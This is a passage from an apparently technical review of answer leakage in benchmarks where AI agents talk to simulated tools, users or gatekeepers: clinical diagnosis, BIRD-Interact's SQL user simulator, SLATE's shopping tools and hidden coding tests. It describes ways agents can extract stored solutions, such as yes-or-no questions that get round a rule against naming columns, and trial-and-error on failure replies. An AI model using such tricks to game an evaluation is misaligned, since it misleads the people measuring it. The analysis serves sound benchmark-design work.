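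Suppose a patient with a urinary tract infection had no white blood cells in the urine, although most such patients do. The gatekeeper reports many white cells, and the agent makes the correct diagnosis from that one value. In the blood results, the gatekeeper writes ordinary numbers and leaves out the small changes the infection caused. The judge weighs all the values and finds less evidence of infection than in the real record, even though the agent received the value it used to make the diagnosis.

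### The agent test and its no-results control

To find out whether simulated results change an agent's score, Zhu and colleagues gave a 14B agent the sex and chief complaint of 721 patients. The agent could order up to five laboratory panels before listing the most likely diagnoses. It put the correct diagnosis first in 20.7% of cases with real results and in 19.3% with results simulated by the 14B gatekeeper, whether the gatekeeper had the full file or the minimal one.

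This test was inconclusive, although these figures alone suggest that the choice of simulator doesn't matter. When the researchers ran the agent with no laboratory results, it still got 19.6% right. An agent that barely uses the results can't be used to measure their quality. Any benchmark with simulated tools could include this control just by switching the tools off. If the score hardly changes, we can learn little about simulators by comparing them on that benchmark.

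A stronger 32B agent gained 1.9 points from real results across all cases, and 4.0 points among the 175 patients in the eight groups whose diagnoses laboratory tests usually establish. The simulator did matter for these patients. The agent ranked the correct diagnosis first 4.0 points more often when the 32B gatekeeper had the full file than when it had the minimal file. With the full file, the correct diagnosis was also in the agent's top five 8.0 points more often than with real results.

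That would be answer leakage, but the evidence is weak. In a group of 175 patients, 4.0 points is seven patients. Compared with real results, the gain in first-place diagnoses was only 1.7 points, or three patients, which could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues chose the subset after the main test and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. They also didn't run the history without the diagnosis line, so they can't tell which of the two helped the agent.

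Explicit hints don't seem to explain the gain, because words such as "elevated" appeared in only 0.4% of the results. Zhu and colleagues suggest that typicalization is the more plausible cause but present this as a hypothesis. A direct test would restore the atypical real values in the simulated reports and check whether the agent's advantage disappears.

### The case text

The clearest result is about what the agent reads before it orders anything. Zhu and colleagues gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 patients, without test results, and asked them for the most likely of the 50 diagnosis groups.

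| Text | Contents | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | Sex and chief complaint | 25.2% |
| Presentation-time text | Sex, the nurse's triage record with vital signs, allergies, earlier illnesses and family history | 25.4% |
| Benchmark summary | A model-written summary of the patient's state before arrival | 39.7% |
| Discharge history | The retrospective history from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

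Zhu and colleagues followed DiagGym's procedure to produce the benchmark summaries. A 14B model wrote them under DiagGym's instructions, which forbid test results, treatments and any hint of a diagnosis, and a filter then rejected the 34.6% that stated the diagnosis. The summaries that passed still raised accuracy by about 14 points over the presentation-time text, and the discharge histories raised it by about 20.

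Zhu and colleagues had found this gap in an exploratory analysis, so they registered a replication on 1,091 other patients from the same cohort. They required both gaps to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. The replication met these criteria, with accuracy of 25.0% from the presentation-time text, 36.2% from the summaries and 43.1% from the discharge histories. The result holds for new patients at this hospital, but nobody has yet shown how large the gap is elsewhere.

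The summaries might also have helped the models because they read more smoothly than a list of triage entries. To test this, the researchers had the same 14B model rewrite the presentation-time text as a narrative. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, so style explains little of the gap. The wording of the question mattered more. A different prompt reduced one model's gap from 14.9 to 10.0 points for the summaries and from 20.7 to 7.1 for the discharge histories, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

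### Why name filters fail

Deleting diagnosis terms lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all the texts. The gaps stayed the same, at 14.8 points for the summaries and 20.3 for the discharge histories. The terms helped the models about equally in all the texts, so they don't explain why the benchmark texts are easier.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented patient, a 68-year-old woman. Her triage record lists weakness as her complaint, along with a fast pulse and low blood pressure. A summary written from her discharge record mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for knee pain. The summary names no disease, so a filter for disease names would accept it. But black stools suggest bleeding in the digestive tract, and ibuprofen is a common cause of such bleeding.

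The most informative words in the real summaries were of the same kind. "Melena", the medical term for black stools, pointed to gastrointestinal bleeding, and "flatus" pointed to a blocked bowel. The researchers also deleted the diagnosis terms and words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and medical history, then retrained a text classifier on what was left. It still identified 49.9% of diagnoses, compared with 35.8% from the chief complaint alone. Much of the signal is in which symptoms the summaries mention, and a filter that removed the symptoms would leave no case to diagnose.

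The same difficulty arises in predicting when patients will leave hospital. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that deleting explicit discharge terms from doctors' notes stops overt leakage but doesn't systematically catch indirect signals. It proposes finding these signals with interpretability tools, which show what a model's predictions depend on.

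### How much of the gap is hindsight?

The woman in the example might have mentioned her black stools as soon as someone asked. In that case the summary contains ordinary medical history, which a doctor would have had at the bedside. But the detail may have come up later, or whoever wrote the discharge summary may have included it because of the diagnosis. The text doesn't show which happened.

MIMIC-IV can't show how much of the 14- and 20-point gaps comes from hindsight, because it has no notes that emergency doctors wrote when the patient arrived. The presentation-time text therefore leaves out what patients said about their current illness, which is often the most useful part of a first consultation. That text did only 0.2 points better than sex and chief complaint alone, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gaps as upper bounds on hindsight.

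The bound isn't quite strict, because the sections on allergies and earlier illnesses also come from the discharge summary. The presentation-time text could therefore contain some hindsight too, which would make the gap look smaller. But these sections added almost nothing to accuracy, so the distortion is probably slight.

The pattern across diseases fits either hindsight or good history-taking. The summaries helped most with diagnoses that usually need imaging or a procedure, by 48 points for a blocked bowel and 45 for an abdominal hernia. They didn't help with nausea or headache, where the chief complaint is already the diagnosis. Testing with notes written before the diagnosis, from a hospital that keeps them, would distinguish the two explanations.

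Builders can improve their benchmarks in the meantime. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing cases from information documented at arrival, or at least reporting a presentation-time score beside the usual one. *EarlyDx* (2026) takes the first approach with 154,834 emergency encounters and restricts the model's input to evidence available at admission. A language model also checks which recorded diagnoses this evidence supports, so that the benchmark can score only those. This is fairer to the model under test, but it removes some of the hardest patients, whose early findings suggested a different diagnosis. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) uses a benchmark of 188 lung patients that releases each case in three stages, so the model makes its first list of possible diagnoses before it sees later findings.

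### Higher scores, nearly the same ranking

The case text also affected agents that could order tests. Zhu and colleagues ran six agents on the same 1,053 patients, with up to eight requests each and real results replayed from the record. Mean accuracy was 30.7% with the presentation-time text, 37.9% with the summaries and 43.2% with the discharge histories. The 7.2-point gap between summaries and presentation-time text was about half the gap without test results, apparently because ordering tests let the agents recover some of what the shorter text left out.

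The agents ranked almost the same on both texts. Of the 15 pairs the six agents form, 14 kept the same order, so Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. Only Qwen2.5 32B and Phi-4 swapped places, and their scores were close on both texts. Qwen2.5 32B led by 0.7 points on the summaries and trailed by 2.6 on the presentation-time text.

So a benchmark with this flaw can still show which of two agents is better when the gap between them is large, but its scores overstate how often either would diagnose real patients correctly. The six agents in the study were far apart, scoring from 22.5% to 38.7% on the presentation-time text. Agents at the top of a leaderboard are often within a few points of each other, and the study can't show whether fixing the flaw would change their order.

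### Leakage through reference databases

Audits of rare-disease diagnosis have found other ways that hindsight enters evaluations. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Yang, Liu and colleagues, which showed that language models infer rare diseases from treatments mentioned in the case narrative. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) examines the reference database that a diagnostic program consults, which HindAudit doesn't cover.

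The Human Phenotype Ontology lists the known symptoms of each disease and cites a source for every entry. Diagnostic programs compare a patient's symptoms with these lists and rank the diseases by how well they match. Many of the sources are reports about individual patients, and benchmark builders take test patients from the same reports. Once curators have added a report to the ontology, a program tested on that patient can match the patient's symptoms against a list that includes those same symptoms.

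Ahmed and colleagues used old releases of the database to compare results for 991 patients from 154 publications before and after the database cited each patient's report. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a patient 1 point if the correct disease comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The score was 0.26 before the citation and 0.84 after. When they deleted the entries citing the patient's report from the later release, the score fell to 0.05.

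One would expect the deletion to bring the score back to 0.26. It fell further because the entries for competing diseases had grown in the meantime, and because the deletion also removed facts that other publications supported. To allow for changes in the rest of the database, Ahmed and colleagues subtract the change without the report from the change with it:

(0.84 − 0.26) − (0.05 − 0.26) = 0.79

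This figure still includes the effect of deleting facts that had other sources. Counting only the entries whose only source was the patient's report gave an estimate of 0.37. Adding unrelated papers from the same period changed the score by just 0.002, so the patient's own report almost certainly caused the rise.

These programs are not language-model agents, but an agent could call one as a tool. The agent might then receive the answer from the database even if the gatekeeper and the case text were free of hindsight. Benchmarks based on published cases, such as SDBench, would face the same risk if they let the agent search the medical literature. The risk is lower with private hospital records because their patients rarely appear in reference works.

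### Simulated patients

Some benchmarks also simulate the patient's side of the conversation, which can separately affect scores. According to Zhu and colleagues, PULSE-CARE, a 2026 audit by Dutta, Mishra and colleagues, found that agents' scores changed substantially with a different patient simulator. A score from such a benchmark therefore applies only to the simulator used in the test.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared simulated patients with clinicians who played patients in 60 pairs of scenarios. A model graded an agent's interviews before and after training. The trained agent did better with both kinds of patient, but the standardised gain was 2.11 with simulated patients and 1.48 with clinicians. The agent had trained with the same patient simulator, so it may have adapted to that simulator's habits. The gains in individual scenarios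 had a correlation of only 0.14 between the two settings, so results with simulated patients gave little indication of where training had helped most with clinicians.

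## BIRD-Interact: limiting what a simulator may reveal

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for agents that query databases. The agent must turn an ambiguous request into a query in SQL, the standard database language. It can first ask clarifying questions of a simulated user, a language model that is given the correct query. Like a simulated patient, this model plays a person rather than a tool, but it faces the same problem as a label-based tool because it has to answer from the stored solution without revealing it.

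Twelve trained annotators created the 600 tasks in the full version by taking clear requests with known solutions and making them vague, for example by asking for "elderly people" without an age. They also removed entries from the documentation that the agent can consult, so that only the user can explain certain terms. For each gap, they stored the fragment of the correct query that fills it, such as the condition "age > 80". A task has about four gaps on average. The annotators had to make sure that each task was unsolvable without the clarifications, and that an expert who had them could rebuild the exact query.

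Answer leakage here means the simulated user tells the agent more than a real user would. That standard is hard to apply because no real user made these vague requests. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with a vague goal and no answer in mind, but they give the simulator the correct query so it can answer sensible questions the annotators didn't foresee.

### Selecting before wording

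SDBench's gatekeeper sees the whole case file and follows a list of rules as it writes. BIRD-Interact splits this job between two model calls. The first call reads the agent's question and chooses one of three actions, without writing a reply:

- AMB means that the question concerns a gap annotated in advance. The model names the gap, which identifies the stored fragment.
- LOC means that the question is reasonable but concerns some other detail of the query. A parser breaks the correct query into a tree of clauses, functions, column names and values, and the model picks the part that fits the question.
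- UNA means that the simulator should refuse.

Once the selection is complete, the second call writes a reply in everyday language for the chosen action. The selection is semantic filtering, as with Geollm-QA's object classes, but here the labels are pieces of a query. For example, a question containing "how many" can match the function COUNT.

In an invented example, a shop manager asks for "our top customers for 2025 and their total spending". The correct query is:

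```sql
SELECT customer_name, SUM(amount) AS total_spent
FROM orders
WHERE order_year = 2025
GROUP BY customer_name
ORDER BY total_spent DESC
LIMIT 10;
```

The annotators marked "top" as a gap because it could refer to spending or number of orders, and because the request doesn't say how many customers to list.

| The agent's question | Action | Fragment selected | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
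| What makes a customer "top"? | AMB | ORDER BY total_spent DESC LIMIT 10 | The manager wants the ten biggest spenders |
| Should there be one line per customer or one per order? | LOC | GROUP BY customer_name | One line per customer |
| Can you send me the finished query? | UNA | None | Nothing |

An agent can learn from a refusal. The first call's instructions reserve UNA for questions that neither concern an annotated gap nor need an answer. If the agent asks whether to exclude business customers and gets a refusal, it can infer that the correct query has no such condition. A real manager would probably have said no, which would have given the agent the same information. But if the manager had no view, the refusal would settle a point that a real conversation would have left open.

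### The writer still sees the whole query

The selection would strictly limit the reply if the second call received only the chosen fragment. But the prompt that Huo and colleagues publish for this call also contains the whole correct query, all its fragments, every annotated gap and the original clear request. It tells the model to follow the chosen action and not to reveal any SQL or any steps towards the solution. In the notation for label-based tools, the strict design and the published one are:

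Strict: R = format(filter(q, L))

BIRD-Interact: R = format(filter(q, L), L)

Because of the extra L, the selection guides the writer but can't stop it from using the rest of the solution. If the agent asks whether the manager wants one line per customer, the writer could reply "Yes, just the ten biggest spenders". This also reveals what "top" means, which the agent hadn't asked.

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this kind of leak while building *ARCS*, another benchmark of ambiguous database questions. Their first simulator had all the gaps and intended answers in a single prompt, and it often revealed answers to gaps the question wasn't about. They then adopted BIRD-Interact's two stages, but their second stage writes the reply using only the gaps that the first stage identified, so it has no other answers to reveal if the first stage selects correctly.

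ARCS can also be used to check for such leaks, because it gives the same question several intended meanings. A builder could keep the answer to one gap fixed, change the hidden answer to another, and ask only about the first. If the replies change systematically with the hidden answer, the simulator is leaking it.

The *ABISS* benchmark (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) makes refusals safer by using a fixed sentence, which can't reveal part of the solution because no model writes it. Three models vote on whether a question is relevant, technical or irrelevant, and a tie counts as irrelevant. Irrelevant questions, including attempts to extract the correct query, get the fixed refusal.

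### The test on inappropriate questions

Huo and colleagues built UserSim-Guard to test their simulator. It contains 2,100 questions, which seven annotators wrote and labelled with the correct action. The UNA questions are direct requests for the correct query, the database's structure or step-by-step guidance. The annotators phrased questions in terse, normal and wordy styles, and a second annotator checked each one.

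BIRD-Interact compared its simulator with an ordinary one that writes its reply in one step. The ordinary simulator's prompt contains the annotated gaps and the correct query, and tells it to refuse any question that isn't about one of the gaps. A separate language model, Qwen3-235B, rated the replies as perfect, acceptable or bad. The table shows the share of bad replies to UNA questions, calculated from the reported accuracies.

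| Model behind the simulator | One step | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.4% | 4.6% |

Huo and colleagues highlight failure rates of up to 67.4% for the ordinary simulator and as low as 2.7% for theirs, but these figures come from different models. The largest drop for a single model, from 67.4% to 4.6%, is still large. Accuracy on the legitimate questions also rose, from 87.7–92.3% to 93.6–95.0%, so the improvement didn't come from refusing everything.

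The choice of model matters in practice. The BIRD-INTERACT (2025) website lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as the simulator for its leaderboards, and this model had the highest failure rate of the three with the two-stage design. If failures were independent, an agent that made five inappropriate requests would get at least one bad reply about half the time:

1 − (1 − 0.127)^5 ≈ 0.49

Some bad replies don't give away the answer, though, because they respond to UNA questions about the database's structure, which the agent can look up anyway.

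The test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating selection from wording, because the two-stage prompts explicitly forbid revealing SQL or solution steps, while the one-step prompt has only a general instruction to refuse. A one-step simulator with the same prohibitions would have been a fairer comparison.

A bigger limitation is that the published prompt gives the judge the agent's question and the simulator's reply, but not the correct query or the annotators' label. The judge can spot a reply that contains SQL, but it can't check whether "the ten biggest spenders" is the right meaning of "top", or recognise that a reply has filled a gap the agent didn't ask about. The test is therefore good evidence about blatant leaks but weak evidence about the subtler ones that Hu and colleagues found.

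The published results also don't show how often the first call chooses the wrong action, because they cover only the final reply. A wrong choice can do harm in two ways. If the model classifies a request for the solution as LOC, it selects a fragment to release, and if it classifies a fair question as UNA, the agent doesn't get information it needs. Huo and colleagues could have reported this error rate separately, since the annotators labelled every question with the correct action.

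Sullutrone and colleagues tested their similar design by checking 220 simulated replies by hand. They estimated that 94.6% of all questions got the right label, and none of the replies they checked leaked SQL or details of the database's structure.

### Agreement with human users

Huo and colleagues also had human experts play the user for seven agents on 100 tasks. They measured the correlation between the agents' success rates when working with human users and when working with simulated ones. With GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.84 for the two-stage simulator and 0.61 for the ordinary one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 0.79 and 0.54.

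These results favour the two-stage design, but they come from only seven agents. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.24 to 0.98 around the 0.84, which includes 0.61. Correlation also measures only whether the agents' scores rise and fall together, so it wouldn't change if a simulator leaked enough to raise every agent's success rate by 20 percentage points. Detecting that would require comparing the success rates themselves.

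### Many permitted questions

UserSim-Guard tests questions one at a time, so it can't measure how much an agent learns over a whole conversation. Each reply might be acceptable even if together they reveal the query. To some extent this is intended, since the annotators had to ensure that the clarifications were enough for an expert to rebuild the query. LOC is a concern because it also lets the agent collect details that a real user wouldn't know or think about.

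*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reuses BIRD-Interact's tasks and its two-stage simulator, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both agent and user. In one task, the user wants a ranking of museum artifacts that need urgent care, with each artifact's ID, name, historical era and score. The annotators had marked three gaps: what "urgent care" means, how to rank the artifacts, and how to calculate a score called the Conservation Priority Index.

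The agent asked five questions. It learned that the ranking should use this index, and that it should calculate the index with an exact formula, which it was given, instead of taking it from an existing column with a similar name. It also learned that "historical era" meant the column ArtDynasty, and that the list should run from highest to lowest without a column of rank numbers. Those replies settled nearly everything in the final query except the table names and joins, which the agent could get from the database.

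A museum employee might well know the formula and would certainly know how to sort the list, but it is less clear that they would know the column names. Huo and colleagues tell their judge that questions such as "Which column" are usually unanswerable. The agent got the same information by naming a column and asking the user to confirm it. An agent can therefore easily get around a rule against revealing column names if the simulator answers yes-or-no questions about them.

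BIRD-Interact limits the number of questions, which also limits how much can leak this way. In the version with a fixed conversation format, the agent may ask as many questions as there are annotated gaps, plus three by default. In the version where the agent plans its own steps, it has a budget of

B = 6 + 2m + 2p

where m is the number of gaps and p is the user's patience, normally 3. With four gaps, the budget is 20. A question costs 2 and submitting a query costs 3, so the agent could ask eight questions and still submit once.

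The agents Huo and colleagues tested rarely came close to that limit. They asked for clarification only about once per task, and more than 80% of the 50 failures the researchers examined came from gaps the agent hadn't resolved. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may ask more.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of asking more questions by instructing their agent to ask a set number on each of 171 tasks. Accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. In the ten-question runs, an average of 4.8 questions per task concerned annotated gaps, 2.9 concerned less important details, and 1.8 were unanswerable.

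This rise isn't evidence of leakage. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent could solve when it received all the annotated clarifications in advance, and even with ten questions it didn't solve them all. The extra questions may have helped it find gaps it would otherwise have missed.

A result above that ceiling would be more suspicious. According to the BIRD-INTERACT website, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with enough conversation than with a complete, unambiguous request at the start. Huo and colleagues attribute such gains to efficient interaction. But the simulator may also have revealed details of the correct query that weren't in the unambiguous request, or the agent may have benefited from feedback on failed attempts.

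Sullutrone and colleagues make a similar comparison, but their agents did worse with the simulated user than when given the intended meaning in advance. On ambiguous questions, agents that knew the question's category and could talk to the simulated user got 64.6% right on one dataset and 78.9% on the other, compared with 72.4% and 84.6% when they were given the meaning. However, ABISS allows at most three clarifying questions, which is too few to show what a long series would reveal.

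The same comparison could measure accumulated leakage in BIRD-Interact. One group of runs would start with all the annotated clarifications, and the other would let the agent question the simulator freely. Both groups would get the same number of attempts at the query and the same feedback. If the agent did better when it asked questions, the simulator would probably be revealing more than the annotators intended. Repeating the runs with LOC switched off would show whether the extra information came from LOC.

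## SLATE: responses that depend on a stored solution

In SLATE, the stored solution determines whether a tool call works, whereas in BIRD-Interact it determines what a simulated user may reveal. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) introduced SLATE as a benchmark of online-shopping tasks. It has 1,000 invented tools for jobs such as tracking orders and setting up discounts.

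SLATE's labels are reference trajectories that store an output for each correct call. A call that has the same meaning as a stored call gets the stored output, and any other call gets a default reply with no useful information. Claude 3.7 wrote the tasks, the tools and the outputs.

In a published example, a seller wants a summer promotion for a water bottle, with 15% off for customers who buy at least two. The agent receives a plan in words, with steps such as "Set up promotion parameters", and has to choose a tool and its arguments for each step. The lookup table for the first three calls looks like this:

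| Tool | Arguments that match | Stored output |
|---|---|---|
| get_product_details | The bottle's stock code, TF-WB-2023 | Product ID P-TF-WB-2023-001 |
| create_promotion | That product ID, 15% off, at least 2 units, minimum purchase of $35, June 1 to August 31, 2024 | Promotion ID PROMO-TF-2024-S001 |
| create_promo_code | That promotion ID and the code SUMMERTF24 | Code ID PC-SUMMERTF24-001 |

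Each call needs an ID from the one before, so an early mistake usually spoils the later calls too.

### Matching whole calls

SLATE has to match a tool and all its arguments, whereas the filter in Geollm-QA only has to match the name of an object class. SLATE's matcher accepts differences in wording and format, such as a date written as 06/01/2024 instead of 2024-06-01. This can produce a false match, because in much of Europe 06/01/2024 means January 6.

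Small matching errors add up over a long task. SLATE's tools have about three arguments each, so a plan with ten calls has about 30. If the matcher accepted each valid argument 98% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that made no mistakes would complete the plan only 0.98^30 ≈ 55% of the time.

*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design earlier for 1,000 travel-booking tasks, with real responses from Booking.com's services, and it explains how the agent's calls are matched to stored ones. A program first checks the form of each call and returns a specific error if, for example, an argument is missing. An embedding model then turns each call's tool name and arguments into a single vector, and the program pairs the agent's calls with the stored calls for that step so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.

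The two calls in a pair count as equivalent if they are identical, if they return the same response, or if GPT-4o judges that they mean the same thing. The second rule covers default values, such as a hotel search that specifies one adult and another that omits the number, because the default is one. The third covers different wordings, such as "NY" and "New York". An equivalent call gets the stored response, and any other call gets a fixed error message.

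### What success and failure replies reveal

Suppose the agent sets the water bottle's discount to 10% by mistake. A real shop would create the promotion and return an ID, because 10% is a valid discount. SLATE returns the default reply, so the agent can infer that something in its call was wrong. This is answer leakage, because the agent can now guess the correct call better than it could with a real shop. Rejecting a stock code that doesn't exist leaks nothing, since a real shop would reject it too.

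This only works if the agent recognises the default reply. Wei and colleagues say that the reply signals a failed step, but in their example it is "different default value", which might look like an ordinary ID. However, each tool gives the same default reply in every context, so an agent could call a tool with nonsense arguments, note the reply, and recognise it from then on. In MIMIC-CDM, "not available" similarly revealed that the doctors hadn't ordered a test.

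An invented example shows how much this can shorten a search. A task has ten steps with five candidate tools each, and only one tool per step matches the stored solution. If the agent sees after every call whether it matched, it needs at most 5 × 10 = 50 trials, and 30 on average. If it learns only whether the finished plan was right, it may have to try all 5^10 = 9,765,625 complete plans, and about 4.9 million on average.

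The example assumes that the right tool is always among the five and that the agent fills in the arguments correctly and recognises the default reply. It also assumes that the agent can retry without limit and that a wrong call has no penalty or lasting effect. In a real shop, a mistaken refund or cancellation can be hard to undo. If several plans lead to the correct result, searching complete plans takes less time than the example suggests.

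The basic agent in the SLATE experiments can't search this way because it makes only one choice per step, but an agent that may restart the whole task can. Each failed run reveals the first wrong choice, and there are at most four wrong choices at each of the ten steps, so the agent finishes by its 41st run.

Even one retry per step would substantially raise the completion rate. An agent that picks the right tool 70% of the time completes all ten steps in 0.7^10 ≈ 3% of tasks. If it can retry each failed step once and half of those retries succeed, its success rate per step rises to 85%, and it completes 0.85^10 ≈ 20% of tasks.

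### Sensible calls that fail

The default reply also makes the tools less realistic. Before creating the promotion, a careful agent might check whether the water bottle is already on sale. A real shop's tool would return the answer, but the stored solution has no such call, so the agent gets the default reply. Only 253 of the 1,000 tools appear in any stored solution. The other 747 can return something useful only if the matcher treats the call as equivalent to a stored one.

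Wei and colleagues say that SLATE accommodates "diverse yet functionally valid execution trajectories", and their results partly support this. A task succeeds if the final result matches the stored one, so a harmless extra call doesn't count against the agent. In 51.5% of the 68 failed plans that their search method later corrected, the new tool had a different name from the stored one but produced an equivalent output.

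The scores also suggest that tasks can succeed without the stored tools. In the best run with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, only 36.4% of the chosen tools were the stored ones, yet 67.8% of the tasks succeeded. If every call had to use the stored tool and the agent's choices were independent, a plan with just five calls would succeed 0.6% of the time. Either many of the tools are interchangeable or the matcher also accepts some wrong ones. Checking a sample of the accepted substitutes by hand would show which.

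SLATE accepts variants of the stored calls but not a different solution, because the agent has to follow the given plan and the lookup table has no outputs for steps outside it. Wei and colleagues list the fixed plan among the benchmark's limitations.

Zhong and colleagues tried to ensure that each task had only one valid path by removing tools with overlapping functions and deleting parts of the responses. For example, a search for New York could return separate location IDs for downtown, the airports and other places, and the annotators kept only one. This makes sensible calls less likely to fail, but it also reveals which location the stored solution uses, so the agent no longer has to choose.

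The stored solution can also be wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* covers two benchmarks other than SLATE that compare an agent's work with stored results. Its expert reviewers disagreed with 40 of 200 verdicts on one and 11 of 112 on the other. In one task, a customer wants to cancel two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but failed because the stored answer, $1,628, included the flights to be cancelled. In SLATE, an error like this could affect the tool replies as well as the score, because both depend on the stored solution.

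A builder can measure how often a simulator wrongly rejects calls when a real version of the tool exists. *MCP-Persona* did this by reconstructing the data as it stood before each recorded call and giving it to the simulator. A simulator given only the documentation often rejected valid calls because its underlying model made up restrictions. SLATE's tools are invented, so its builders would need people to judge which rejected calls were reasonable.

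The simulator could instead answer each call from the tool's specification, as Castellani and colleagues do. It would then create the promotion with a 10% discount, because the specification allows it, and the agent wouldn't learn that it had misread the request. Their simulator had few mismatches with working tools, mostly in details such as whether a tool checks the login before or after the arguments. The benchmark would need to change its scoring, though, because a newly written promotion ID wouldn't match the stored one. It could check facts about the result instead, such as the discount and the dates.

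### A search that checks the answer

Wei and colleagues also propose a search method, Entropy-Guided Branching, and test it on SLATE. In the first run, the agent samples ten possible calls at each step and carries out the one whose tool got the most votes. It also records how divided the votes were, using the entropy

E = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of votes for tool t. If all ten votes agree, E is 0. If they split evenly between two tools, it is 0.69.

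The benchmark then compares the final output with the reference. If they don't match, the search returns to the step with the highest entropy, tries another tool that got votes there, and redoes the later steps. It repeats this until an output matches or the budget runs out, so the reference determines whether the search continues and which run it returns.

The table compares this method with others on SLATE and on an adapted version of the UltraTool benchmark. ReAct alternates reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion generates written advice after a failed run and uses it in the next attempt. LATS explores a tree of possible calls.

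| Method | Retries guided by success or failure | SLATE, Claude Sonnet 4 | UltraTool, GPT-OSS-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | No | 29.3% | 69.0% |
| Majority vote, no branching | No | 32% | 69.3% |
| LATS | Yes | 36.5% | 71.3–82.0% |
| Reflexion | Yes | 44.7% | 77.3% |
| Entropy-Guided Branching (sampling) | Yes | 54.0% | 79.7% |

Without the check, voting adds about 3 percentage points on SLATE and 0.3 on UltraTool. Nearly all the rest of the gain comes from retries that start and stop according to the reference. On SLATE, the success rate rises from 32% with a single run to 60% with a budget of ten. The reported gains therefore depend on having the reference at test time, which a seller using the agent wouldn't have. A real shop can confirm only that it created a promotion, not that it was the one the seller wanted.

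Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the methods with retries are scored on the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts. ReAct gets only one attempt. If ReAct's attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed in about 82% of tasks (1 − (1 − 0.293)^5). The real figure would be lower, because an agent tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly, but the study should have included this comparison.

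The search method's lead over Reflexion is more informative, since both methods use information about whether a run has failed. Entropy seems to help find mistakes. In the runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen tool differed from the stored one in 50.7% of the steps with the lowest entropy and in more than 93% of those with the highest. But entropy can't replace the reference, because 184 of the 349 mismatches were in the lowest-entropy group, where the model was confident.

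This problem is older than SLATE. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) re-examined reports that models improve their answers by reviewing them. Those tests had used the correct label to decide when the model should stop revising. When the model had to decide for itself, its accuracy fell. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) found the same problem in models that locate objects in images over several attempts. The gains came from using the correct box to select the attempt that overlapped most with it.

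### How well agents use the signal

Wei and colleagues report that agents struggle to correct themselves from success or failure feedback when they have many tools to choose from. With Claude Sonnet 4, Reflexion completed more tasks than ReAct, but a smaller share of its tools matched the stored ones (61.5% versus 66.4%). Wei and colleagues conclude that Reflexion often replaced correct choices with wrong ones and succeeded partly by luck. Some of the replacements may have been equivalent tools with other names, which this measure counts as errors.

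SLATE attributes the agents' poor correction partly to a lack of step-by-step feedback from the simulator. This is hard to reconcile with its description of the simulator, which returns a failure signal for every mismatched call. Perhaps the agents didn't recognise the default replies as failures. One could test this by rerunning the agents with an explicit "this call failed" message, and again with plausible results for mismatched calls. If all three versions gave similar scores, the agents weren't using what the default replies leak about the stored solution.

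The memory experiment suggests that agents can learn a lot from past runs. ReAct's success rate rose from 29.3% to 86.3% when it had access to records of 50 other tasks. The records may contain useful examples, but they may also reveal which of the 1,000 tools ever return anything useful, which would let the agent rule out most of them.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) told five models only whether their first answer was right. This raised accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points over unaided self-reflection, and much of the gain came from models no longer abandoning correct answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found larger gains when it told models that they were wrong but not where. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 21% to 67%,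 compared with 31% for a majority vote over ten answers.

GPQA's questions have four options, so a model that is repeatedly told its answer is wrong can find the right one by elimination. On AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the same model's score rose from 9% to 25%, only slightly above the 21% from a majority vote. SLATE's steps are more like GPQA when the agent has narrowed the choice to a few tools, and more like AIME when one of its arguments is wrong and it hasn't identified which.

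### Hidden tests as a tool

A tool can also leak by running the grading program itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built such a tool in September 2026 for *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study of how to make teams of language-model agents cheaper. In one setting, a team of six agents writes Python programs, and two of them can run their code against the dataset's hidden tests. If the code fails, the agent sees the error and can try again up to three times.

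Zhang and colleagues say that "no test-case information leaks", because the agent sees only the error and never the tests. But the same tests determine the final score, so an agent whose program passes knows its answer is correct before submitting it. Ordinarily, a programmer could run only their own tests. The error can also reveal part of a test, because Python's error reports often quote the line that failed. That line may contain the test's input and expected output, so the builder has to remove it.

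The leak barely affected the scores. With the tool, the team averaged 69.3% accuracy on two coding benchmarks, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Without tools, it averaged 67.9% (85.7% on HumanEval and 50.0% on LiveCodeBench). The difference of about 1.5 percentage points could be chance, since scores on another task varied by about as much from run to run.

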